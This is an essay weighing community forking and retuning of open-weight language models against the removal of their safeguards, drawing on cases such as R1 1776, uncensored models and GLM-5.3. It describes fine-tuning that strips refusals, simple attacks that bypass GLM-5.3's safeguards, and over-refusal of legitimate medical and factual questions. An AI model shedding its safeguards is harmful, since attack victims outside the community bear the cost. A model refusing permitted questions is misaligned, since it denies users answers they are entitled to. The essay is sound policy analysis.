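# Forking aligned AI models: value pluralism or removed safeguards

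## What it means to fork an aligned model

Forking an aligned AI model means copying a model whose developer trained it to behave safely, changing the copy, and developing it separately from the original. The practice spread after large companies such as Meta, Google, Mistral AI and Alibaba let anyone download their language models. People who download one can retrain it for purposes the company never had in mind. Some observers welcome the variety because they do not want a few companies to decide how every community's AI talks and what it values. Others object that retraining also lets anyone remove the behaviour that stops a model from helping with a crime.

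Suppose a company publishes an aligned model and three parties copy it. A university group retrains its copy on news and web pages in a minority language so that speakers of that language can use it. A hospital retrains another on its own patient records to draft discharge notes. An anonymous uploader alters a third until it stops refusing requests, then puts it back online and boasts that it never refuses. All three have done much the same thing technically, and many licences give them the same right to do it. Should the company, the sites that host the copies and the governments that regulate them welcome forking if it produces all three models, and can they have the first two without the third?

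All of these exist, though not as copies of a single original. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 to Basque with a corpus of 4.3 million documents. About 1,680 Basque speakers compared models' answers in pairs and clearly preferred the adapted small model to the original. Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026), in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, did similar work for Wolof, which 23 million people speak, mostly in Senegal. They cite cost, governance and sovereignty as problems with relying on a company's online service. They also work for Orange, a French telecoms firm, so the people who build a model for a community do not always belong to it. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) covers Yiddish and lists earlier models for Estonian, Kazakh and Setswana.

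*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining Mistral's Mixtral model on about 4,400 past cases at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland. The team kept the records and the model on the hospital's own machines to comply with privacy law. Four doctors who tried to tell the model's notes from human ones did no better than chance. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site where people publish models.

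### Open weights, fine-tuning and safety training

A language model is a file of numbers, usually billions of them, called parameters or weights, which determine what text the model produces in reply to a given input. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous quantity of writing and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the prediction. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model as open-weight when anyone can freely download its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, so it can watch for abuse, cut off a user or replace the model. It can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible.

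Fine-tuning is more training of the same general kind, applied to a finished model with far fewer examples. It can change a model's style and manners sharply, but the result still owes most of what it is to its ancestor. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, lists what a fine-tuned model inherits: its knowledge, its way of cutting text into units, its cultural associations, whatever training data it memorised, and its licence. (Câmara founded a company that builds its own models, and so has an interest in stressing the dependence.)

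Safety training is itself one or more rounds of fine-tuning. After its initial training, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a poison. The developer then trains it on examples and ratings of good and bad answers until it refuses requests that could cause serious harm, or handles them carefully. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so later training can alter them too. They are also the only protection that a downloader receives. Câmara points out that much of the protection users notice in large assistants comes from filters and monitoring programs around the model, which stay on the company's servers.

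### How much of a fork a derivative is

The word comes from programming, where a running program can make a copy of itself that then runs independently. A software project forks, according to Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, when some of its developers, or outsiders, start a completely independent line of development from its code. They set four conditions:

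1. a new project name;
2. a branch, meaning a copy of the code that from then on changes separately;
3. parallel infrastructure, such as a separate website, version-control system and mailing lists;
4. a new developer community, with no overlap with the old one.

The word "fork" has since taken on a looser meaning. On GitHub, the dominant site for sharing code, a fork is any public copy of a project, and people often make one only to prepare a change to offer back to the upstream, the project they copied. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, call copies made for this purpose social forks and reserve the name hard fork for a copy that is developed separately from the original.

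Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, also fork. Many computers keep identical copies of the ledger by following the same rules. If some switch to incompatible rules while others keep using the old ones, the result is a chain split, meaning two ledgers with a common past, each with its own rules and coin. Blockchain developers call any incompatible rule change a "hard fork", even if everyone adopts it, so the term has a different meaning there than in software.

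A typical model derivative (any model that somebody made from another) meets two of the four conditions. It is a branch, and it nearly always has a new name, although the upstream licence can dictate part of that name. Llama 3.1's licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to begin its name with "Llama". The derivative usually lacks separate infrastructure. It gets a page on Hugging Face, which often hosts its upstream too, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes how tags on such pages link a model to its parent. A separate community is rarer still. 10a Labs found that 61 per cent of accounts that publish models without their safeguards had published exactly one, and a person who uploads one model and leaves has not formed a community. The Basque group comes closest to meeting all four conditions, with its own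 corpus, code repository and volunteer testers. The hospital built its model to run inside its own network and needs neither a website nor a following.

Two other terms from Robles and González-Barahona often fit better than "fork". A derivation is a new system that stays compatible with the one it builds on, as versions of Linux do with each other. A mod is an enthusiast's addition that needs the original in order to run. An adapter, a small file of changes that works only on top of the upstream weights, fits the definition of a mod almost exactly. A quantised copy is the upstream model compressed for smaller computers, and hardly counts as a change. "Fork" suits a derivative that somebody continues to develop.

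Even then, forking a model differs from forking code. A programmer can copy a single fix from one project into another, and Zhou and colleagues found that a substantial number of hard forks still exchange changes with their upstream at least occasionally. Retrained weights contain no separate fix to copy, so when the upstream company publishes a better version, the maker of a fork usually has to repeat the retraining on it or stay with the old one.

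### Retuning, removal and accident

Value retuning is further training meant to change a model's norms, tone, language or political stance while keeping its safeguards. The Basque and Wolof models are examples. Safeguard removal is a deliberate change to a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Deliberately removing refusals does not establish how the model will be used. Of 1,643 applications that 10a Labs linked to such models, it classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

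Incidental safeguard loss is the unintended weakening of safeguards by training for another purpose. Sainz and colleagues seem to have encountered it. They did no safety training of their own and expected the original Llama model's refusals to carry over. After retraining, their 8-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe answers to unsafe prompts rose from 8 to 24 per cent in Basque and from 4 to 16 per cent in English. The original model understood Basque so poorly that its answers were often muddled and harmless, which explains part of the Basque rise but not the English one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates fell from 20 to 4 per cent in Basque and from 8 to 4 per cent in English. All these figures are multiples of four, as they would be if the test had only 25 unsafe prompts per language. The English rise would then amount to three extra unsafe answers.

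Classifying a fork requires knowing both what its maker was trying to change and how the modified model handles harmful requests. Makers often publish only what they were trying to change.

When asked about the Tiananmen protests of 1989 or the status of Taiwan, DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, declines to answer or repeats an official line. The American search company Perplexity retrained it to remove what Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, calls "Chinese Communist Party censorship". *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the original censored around 85 per cent of sensitive questions in Perplexity's test and the new version censored none. Perplexity intended to retune the model's values, but it is unclear whether the safeguards survived, because its page reports tests of sensitive topics and reasoning but none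 of harmful requests.

Microsoft retrained the same model on data that included 110,000 safety examples. According to the *MAI-DS-R1* page, the retrained model answered 99.3 per cent of a set of previously blocked questions, level with R1 1776 (the page's summary has "blocked" where it evidently means "unblocked"). On 320 harmful requests, it produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or the original. Microsoft was testing its own product, but the result suggests that a single round of training can remove a model's political refusals and add protective ones.

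### One refusal, two names

The two sorts of refusal are still hard to tell apart from outside, partly because they come from the same stage of training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) traces R1's political refusals to the alignment stage, which also shapes its other behaviour. Researchers also disagree about which refusals count as censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) defines "hard censorship" as an explicit refusal to answer on a political topic. This definition leaves out the reason for the refusal, so it could include declining to help someone intimidate voters. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) treats censorship as a subset of refusals. Its test drops the original request and asks the model only whether it can answer questions about the topics involved, and counts a refusal as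 censorship if the model still refuses.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) classifies R1's refusals by comparing them with those of rival models. It calls the censorship global if R1 and its rivals all refuse a request, as with things like weapons instructions, and local if only R1 refuses. Because the rivals came from OpenAI, Google and Meta, this test would wrongly classify a norm peculiar to American companies as global.

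OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused around 83 per cent of a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A large fraction of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. On Perplexity's own test questions, by contrast, o3-mini refused about 1 per cent. Someone who trains a model to answer everything in the public set may sincerely describe the work as lifting censorship, but they will have removed safeguards. It is safer to ignore the label and ask whether a full answer could help someone cause serious harm. If it could, the refusal is a safeguard, regardless of who objects to it.

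That rule is harder to apply in medicine, because doctors and nurses ask legitimate questions that sound alarming. *CLINIC* (2025), a set of tests for medical models, includes questions that look dangerous but are clinically safe, such as those about opioid use in palliative care or the definition of a lethal dose of morphine. Refusing these questions is a mistake, and training a model to answer them is retuning. The need for this may be smaller than it was. *HealMed* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44 per cent of open-ended medical questions across nine languages, and GPT-5.4 only 0.06 per cent.

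Yet *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic aid for poorly equipped clinics, deliberately blocks requests for drug doses, including lethal ones. Its designers worried mainly about wrong numbers, such as a bad antibiotic dose for a newborn. Misuse is another concern, because a hospice nurse may ask for the lethal dose of morphine in order to stay well below it, but so may someone planning a death. In a hospital, most people asking can be presumed to have a legitimate reason. Published weights can be used outside any such setting, and Bengio and colleagues note that legitimate and malicious uses are then difficult to distinguish. The same frank medical model can therefore count as retuned on a hospital ward but as missing a safeguard on a public website. A fork's changes have to be judged request by request, because a single round of training can correct a hundred false refusals and also remove a real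 safeguard.

### Licences

The upstream licence limits what a fork's maker may lawfully do. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any reuse and lets people license their changes under other terms. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to license it under the same terms. A behavioural-use licence forbids listed uses and requires derivatives to keep the same restrictions.

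*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) shows that licences with acceptable-use policies, which list permitted and forbidden uses, are replacing open licences when measured by downloads. But Laufer and colleagues, who studied family trees of models, found that derivatives tend to have looser terms than their parents, at times contrary to the parent's licence, a pattern called licence drift. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is also unclear who should be responsible for a model that somebody has modified to do harm.

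### Signs of pluralism and of fragmentation

Supporters of forking often call pluralism what critics call fragmentation. Research on software forks can help make these terms testable. Robles and González-Barahona summarise the traditional complaint that forks split the community, duplicate effort, reduce communication and produce incompatible programs. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the developers of the Marlin 3D-printing firmware fixed a fault two years after Ultimaker, a hard fork of Marlin, had fixed the same one. But the maintainers they interviewed mostly saw forks more favourably, as alternatives that serve other needs and do not compete with the upstream project. Adapted to models, these two views give the following signs of fragmentation and pluralism.

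| What to look at | Useful pluralism | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The fork serves people whom the upstream serves badly, and they prefer it in a direct comparison | Near-identical forks compete for the same users |
| Upkeep | The makers keep correcting and updating the fork | The makers upload once and leave |
| Shared work | Data, tests and repairs pass between fork and upstream | Each group rediscovers faults that another has already fixed |
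| Compatibility | The same tools work with both | Users and toolmakers have to pick a side |
| Labelling | The name and documentation show what changed and on what terms | Users cannot tell which version they have or what its licence allows |
| Safeguards | The fork refuses seriously harmful requests at least as reliably as its upstream | Refusals weaken or disappear from copy to copy, often with no test to show it |

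The safeguards row has no real precedent in the software studies, and none of the reasons for forking that Robles and González-Barahona list resembles a wish to remove a safeguard. The row also needs its own score, because a never-refusing model that is carefully maintained, honestly labeled and appreciated by its users would count as pluralism on every other row.

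## The case for letting communities fork and retune models

People who want communities to be free to fork and retune models usually object that a few companies now decide how an AI should behave for everyone who uses their models, even though reasonable people disagree about it. They argue that a community able to copy a model and leave doesn't have to accept a company's decisions, which gives the company a reason to listen to the community while it is still a user. They also expect that a community's own version will probably suit it better, because the community knows its norms better than a company does. Some makers of unrestricted models go further and argue that refusals are just another set of company values, which users should be free to discard.

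### How far people disagree

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that no company can train a model to suit everyone. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers narrows the range of things it will say, so the raters' preferences crowd out other people's. When OpenAI's researchers introduced their version of this method, they acknowledged that they had aligned their model to one specific group. Peter and Devlin add that current models mostly reflect rich, educated, Western societies. They think much disagreement about values is principled and worth preserving, so they don't expect better ways of averaging preferences to help.

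One reply is that a single model could accommodate many views. It could set out the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each view as often as people in some population hold it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines all three approaches, but argues that current training methods may be fundamentally limited in achieving them. Whoever trains such a model also decides which answers count as reasonable.

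People may also disagree less than the argument assumes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the public writes a model's rules. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, ran the experiment with Anthropic. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles for their behaviour.

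The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

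Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. To stop the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller, the researchers scored each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74. A statement with 99 per cent support in the larger group and 70 per cent in the smaller scores 0.69, even though it is more popular overall. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

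They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. In this kind of training, a model compares pairs of answers against a principle, and the preferred answers guide further training. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts, but the public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

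Human raters found the two models equally helpful but judged Anthropic's version slightly more harmless, by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means it would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. (The paper's results table labels this score "harmfulness", but its text treats it as harmlessness.) Both models had the same political leanings, but the public's model matched the opinions of every political group a little less well, apparently because it declined more often to give an opinion.

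Participants mostly agreed. On an index from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25, about the same as a vote of 87 to 13. This weakens the premise of deep disagreement, though perhaps not by much, because all the participants lived in one country and it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful. The researchers also didn't directly measure how closely the models followed their constitutions, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) points out too.

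### Who sets the values now

*How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (Peter, 2025) gives several reasons to worry about companies choosing a model's values. Reports suggested that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions. Meta announced that its models would accommodate American conservatism more than earlier versions had. Companies also choose what to leave out of the training data. Reboot's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* complains that even the makers of open models describe only vaguely what they filter out as harmful.

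Consulting the public has changed little so far. According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models, although it acknowledged that the public's constitution had little overlap with its own. The participants could only advise the company, whereas a community that forks a model can make the change itself.

But a fork still inherits much of its output from the original model, as Peter concedes. Lu and Van Kleek (2024), in *Model Plurality*, worry that widely used models could standardise the categories people think with, as well as favour some values over others. They therefore want variety in data, architecture (a model's internal design), fine-tuning and the wider ecosystem around models. They hope this would let new values emerge, whereas most proposals for pluralism try to represent the values people already hold. Fine-tuning many copies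 of one company's model would achieve only a small part of what they want.

Forks can strengthen the company that released the original model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that the company can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argues in a piece for the AI Now Institute (2026) that open-source AI offers "rhetorical reassurance" about the industry's concentration and can't deliver what its supporters promise.

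### A fork that escaped a state's limits

R1 1776 is a good test of these arguments because Perplexity made it by retraining DeepSeek-R1 to undo values that a government had imposed. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity then collected 40,000 multilingual prompts that had triggered censored replies and retrained the model with factual answers. The model now discusses who Xi Jinping is and how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. Perplexity also reported that retraining had not weakened the model's reasoning.

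The retraining replaced DeepSeek's judgement with Perplexity's. Perplexity did not disclose its exact sources for the new answers. Keegan objects in *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda* that nobody can know what other information from the model is still slanted.

The correction was also fragile. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. A compressed copy refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the uncompressed model refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed copy through its own online service, so customers got more heavily censored answers than the company's tests had suggested. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

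That smaller version began as Meta's Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek retrained and Perplexity then retrained again. Meta's model answered the Chinese political questions that DeepSeek's version refused. So the freedom to retune the model allowed DeepSeek to introduce the censorship before it allowed Perplexity to remove it.

### The right to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). The two interact because managers have more reason to heed a complaint from someone who could leave. *Effective Voice* (2020) applies these ideas to online communities. Open source developers also know them well, since a maintainer who ignores contributors may lose them to a fork.

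The argument for AI models is that people benefit from being able to fork a model even if they never do it. Ramakrishnan argues in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (2026) that open-weight models can change the market without beating the leading companies' models, as long as they give buyers "a credible right to exit", which restrains prices and limits what providers can dictate. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, makes a similar argument about social media in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. A Utah law requires platforms to let people take their network of contacts to another service, and Tang expects such rules to make platforms compete on how well they look after people.

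Ramakrishnan is writing about business customers, though, and a company may care about losing a bank but hardly notice losing the speakers of a small language. Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses its most effective critics. If the few community members who know how to retrain a model leave to do so, those who stay with the original have fewer people to argue for them.

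Leaving also costs money. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls published weights "inert" on their own, because somebody has to run the model, adapt it, connect it to other tools and keep it up to date. This is less of an obstacle for individuals than it was, because many open models now run on a laptop, as Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* points out. A school system or a national broadcaster would still need servers and staff.

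Communities also depend on companies for the models they fork. In late May 2025, according to Tan and colleagues, people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from Hugging Face about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2 7B, two non-profit alternatives. Meta could stop releasing models or tighten its licence at any time. A community would keep its copy, but it has no right to the next version. The most advanced models cannot be forked at all. David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, warns in Fortune (2026) that they are completely closed and that the trend is accelerating.

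Tan and colleagues propose public AI as the remedy. Public money would pay for training, running and adapting open models, and institutions accountable to the public would host and govern them. Anyone could build on the models, and companies would commit to openness, safety and community control. Sweden's GPT-SW3 is an early example. Its makers trained it because ChatGPT handled Swedish and other Nordic languages poorly. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants something more ambitious, a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier.

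Some critics point out that good chatbots are already cheap or free. Tan and colleagues reply that "access is not governance", since a company can withdraw its service at any time. Other critics expect waste and political capture, an objection Tan and colleagues take more seriously. They answer that public institutions produced GPS and the internet, and that CERN shows such institutions can resist capture. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that open projects also risk capture if they lack long-term funding.

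Capture matters more when a model's values are at stake. Tan and colleagues list four kinds of public AI, one of which is close government control over private companies, and their main example of it is China. A government that pays to run a community's model could also decide what the model may say, which is the situation R1 1776 was meant to avoid.

### Whether communities know their own norms best

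Peter and Devlin argue that the right kind of alignment depends on what a model is for, and that the people it affects should have real power over it. In one of their two imaginary cases, a video game studio uses a language model to voice its characters. Each community that appears in the game trains an adapter that governs how its characters talk and licenses it to the studio. A community that finds a storyline insulting can withdraw the licence, although the studio would still have the file, so withdrawal only works if the studio obeys the law. No community needs another's agreement, and a faction that dislikes its community's version can make its own.

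The other example is a chatbot that advises voters before an election. Peter and Devlin want parties and citizens to take part under central oversight, and the chatbot to present a range of views. If every party ran its own version, voters might hear only what they already believed. So in one of their two examples, even these advocates of decentralised alignment advise against letting every group have its own model.

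The Collective Intelligence Project has tried something similar with real communities. Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a framework that grew out of the constitution experiment with Anthropic. The organisation wanted a process that any group could repeat, with any open model. It works like this:

1. Members propose principles on a website that uses Polis, and vote on each other's proposals.
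2. The software identifies groups with similar voting patterns and keeps only principles that have high support in all of them.
3. When somebody asks a question, the model analyses it against the resulting constitution and drafts an answer.
4. The model checks the draft against the principles and revises it before the user sees it.

Here the constitution guides each answer without changing the model's weights, whereas Huang and colleagues retrained the model. The result is therefore not strictly a fork, but it can give a community some of what it wants from one.

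The organisation tested the framework with several communities and describes three. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that worked in Sinhala, Tamil and English and explained technology policy with local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted one that respected the country's religious and cultural variety and suggested local solutions before outside ones. The Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison sentences, wanted somewhere to ask questions they could not safely ask elsewhere, since therapists employed by parole departments can report conversations to parole agents. Its constitution requires the model always to put legal counsel ahead of contacting a parole officer. This rule is the best evidence here that communities know things companies don't, and the Collective Intelligence Project thinks outside experts would probably have missed the need for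 it.

All three groups finished their constitutions and got working chatbots, but then made little use of them. The organisation concluded that people mostly use chatbots alone and can get what they want from an ordinary one by asking for it. Members had also found it easier to agree on abstract values than to say where existing models failed them. The organisation now thinks shared constitutions would be more useful for systems that individuals can't control, such as a school district's AI tutors or a hospital's triage. It is still unclear whether the communities' versions gave better answers than ordinary models, and the organisation recommends comparing them side by side next.

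A community's leaders may not speak for its members. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* separates the choice of values from who has legitimate authority to choose them. For example, a religious council might commission a model for its congregations and write rules on marriage that many younger members reject. The model may represent the community better than a Californian company's would, but still not reflect the views of many people who have to use it.

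Group-aware consensus offers some protection, because a sizeable group of dissenters can block a principle. With the cut-off from the Anthropic experiment, a principle would need about 85 per cent agreement in each of two equally supportive groups, or about 94 per cent in each of five. But a minority too scattered to form a group can't block a principle, and neither can people who never vote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the original process as a kind of majority rule. Leaders who fork a model don't have to hold a vote at all.

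Tang answers that people belong to many overlapping communities, so no local AI could dominate a person's whole life. This is less reassuring for someone whose school, employer and place of worship all use the same AI. Peter and Devlin admit that respect for local norms can become an excuse for oppression. They suggest that studios may have to moderate what community models produce, which would give some power back to the companies.

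### Refusals as imposed values

Some makers of unrestricted models apply the same reasoning to safety training. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that removes models' refusals, told NPR in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He regards a model as a tool for finding information, like a search engine, and fears that power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models. The AI company Nous Research complains in *Freedom at the Frontier* of models that "hallucinate an authority's form of morality". On its page for a later model, *Hermes 4 14B*, the company presents the model as conforming to the user's values because it is willing to answer requests that other models refuse.

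Hartford connects this view to pluralism in *Uncensored Models*, arguing that American popular culture is not the only culture and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve their own models. Hartford's solution is "composable alignment", in which people start with a model that has no refusals and add the norms they want. On this view, a company's refusals hinder even communities that want strict rules, because they have to build their rules on top of the company's.

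R1's refusal to discuss Tiananmen shows that some refusals are political. But Rager and colleagues found that models differed strongly on politics and much less on illegal activities. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku all refused requests about weapons, human trafficking and fraud. DeepSeek's model was built on Llama, so those two are not independent, but Claude has a different developer. Their agreement makes it hard to dismiss a refusal to help with trafficking as one company's peculiar morality.

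Letting users decide also makes most sense when they bear the consequences. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. People in the building would have had no say in that user's choice of values. Unrestricted models have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, but these might justify giving vetted organisations access without releasing the models to everyone.

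Removing refusals doesn't give a community its own values. A Christian group and a Muslim group that download the same unrestricted model must each still add their own norms, and others who download it don't have to add any. Hartford accepts that popular public chatbots should resist explaining how to build bombs. But once an unrestricted model is public, whoever runs a chatbot on it decides whether to add that safeguard.

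## The cases for restricting forks and for variation within fixed limits

People who want to restrict forks worry about what a capable model without safeguards can do to everyone else, and they want some control over which models developers publish. They mostly don't mind if a community's AI has its own values. Others would let communities change nearly everything about a model except a few fixed limits, such as a refusal to help build weapons. Both groups justify their restrictions as a way to prevent serious harm to outsiders.

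### Harm to people outside the community

A community that gives its model an unusual view of marriage bears most of the consequences, because its members use the model and can complain about it or stop using it. If the community removes the model's refusals instead, its members get fewer pointless refusals, but a scam or an attack the model helps with may hurt someone who has never heard of it. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. People tend to give too little weight to harm they don't suffer themselves, so a community could sincerely decide that removing safeguards is good for its members even if it does more harm than good overall.

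Hirschman's argument about exit doesn't address harm to outsiders, because the victim of a cyberattack can't avoid it by switching models, as a member who dislikes the community's model can. But the externality argument gives no reason to stop a Basque group from teaching a model Basque, or Perplexity from training R1 to discuss Tiananmen, because neither change puts outsiders in much danger.

Unrestricted models may also harm their users. Samuel Hunter is a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. He told NPR that he worries less about the information an unrestricted model gives out than about its encouragement. Some altered models respond enthusiastically to a bomb plan, and he fears the effect on a person with no other social connections.

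### Copies that nobody can recall

Publishing a dangerous model is a harder mistake to correct than withholding a safe one. A company that withholds a model and later decides it was harmless can still publish it, but it can't take back a published model that turns out to help someone make a pathogen. So while nobody is sure what a model can do, waiting has some value even if the model is probably safe. However, the hospital or language group that would have used the model goes without it in the meantime, and waiting achieves less once somebody else has published an equally capable model.

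In the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), Nvidia and its co-signatories urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. But they conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

A single careless group can also publish an unrestricted version that anyone can download, however careful the others are. Suppose that 300 groups copy a model, and that each independently has a one per cent chance of removing its safeguards and publishing the result. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already online.

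But the same reasoning suggests that restricting forks is less useful once a model is public. When one good unrestricted version is already circulating, banning more of them takes little away from the people who want one. The argument is a much stronger reason not to publish the next, more capable model until somebody has tested it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

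### What open models can now do

This would matter little if open models were weak, because a weak model that refuses nothing is of little use to an attacker. The most discussed recent case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, published in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested the model's ability to write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Earlier that year, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave that model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

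GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind, and anyone can download it. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, was testing a competitor here. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published its own assessment twelve days earlier, which also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A different problem is that the attacks seem to have worked without any retraining, since the researchers could try the same ones on Claude. If so, the weakness was in the original model, and a rule against removing safeguards from copies would not have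 prevented this kind of misuse.

Open models are also catching up quickly. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If that gap holds, keeping a dangerous ability out of published weights only delays its spread, giving defenders about half a year to prepare. The 10,000 vulnerabilities suggest that this delay may be worth having.

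Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, as finding no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The finding counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with the model's developer.

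### Who wants restrictions, and of what kind

Few of the people who voice these worries ask for a ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that his company had never advocated one. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails, but the tests would achieve little if its developer could publish it anyway. He also welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

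PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* describes reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Amodei argues that forbidding American companies to use these models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Concern in Congress has focused on forks. House members watched NCITE demonstrate models that do not refuse requests in April 2026, and Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available they were "on kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people get them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone can now operate a state-of-the-art model for "great things and terrible things". Alice benefits from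 concern about safety because it tests models for developers, but Schwartz also defends some uses of unrestricted models.

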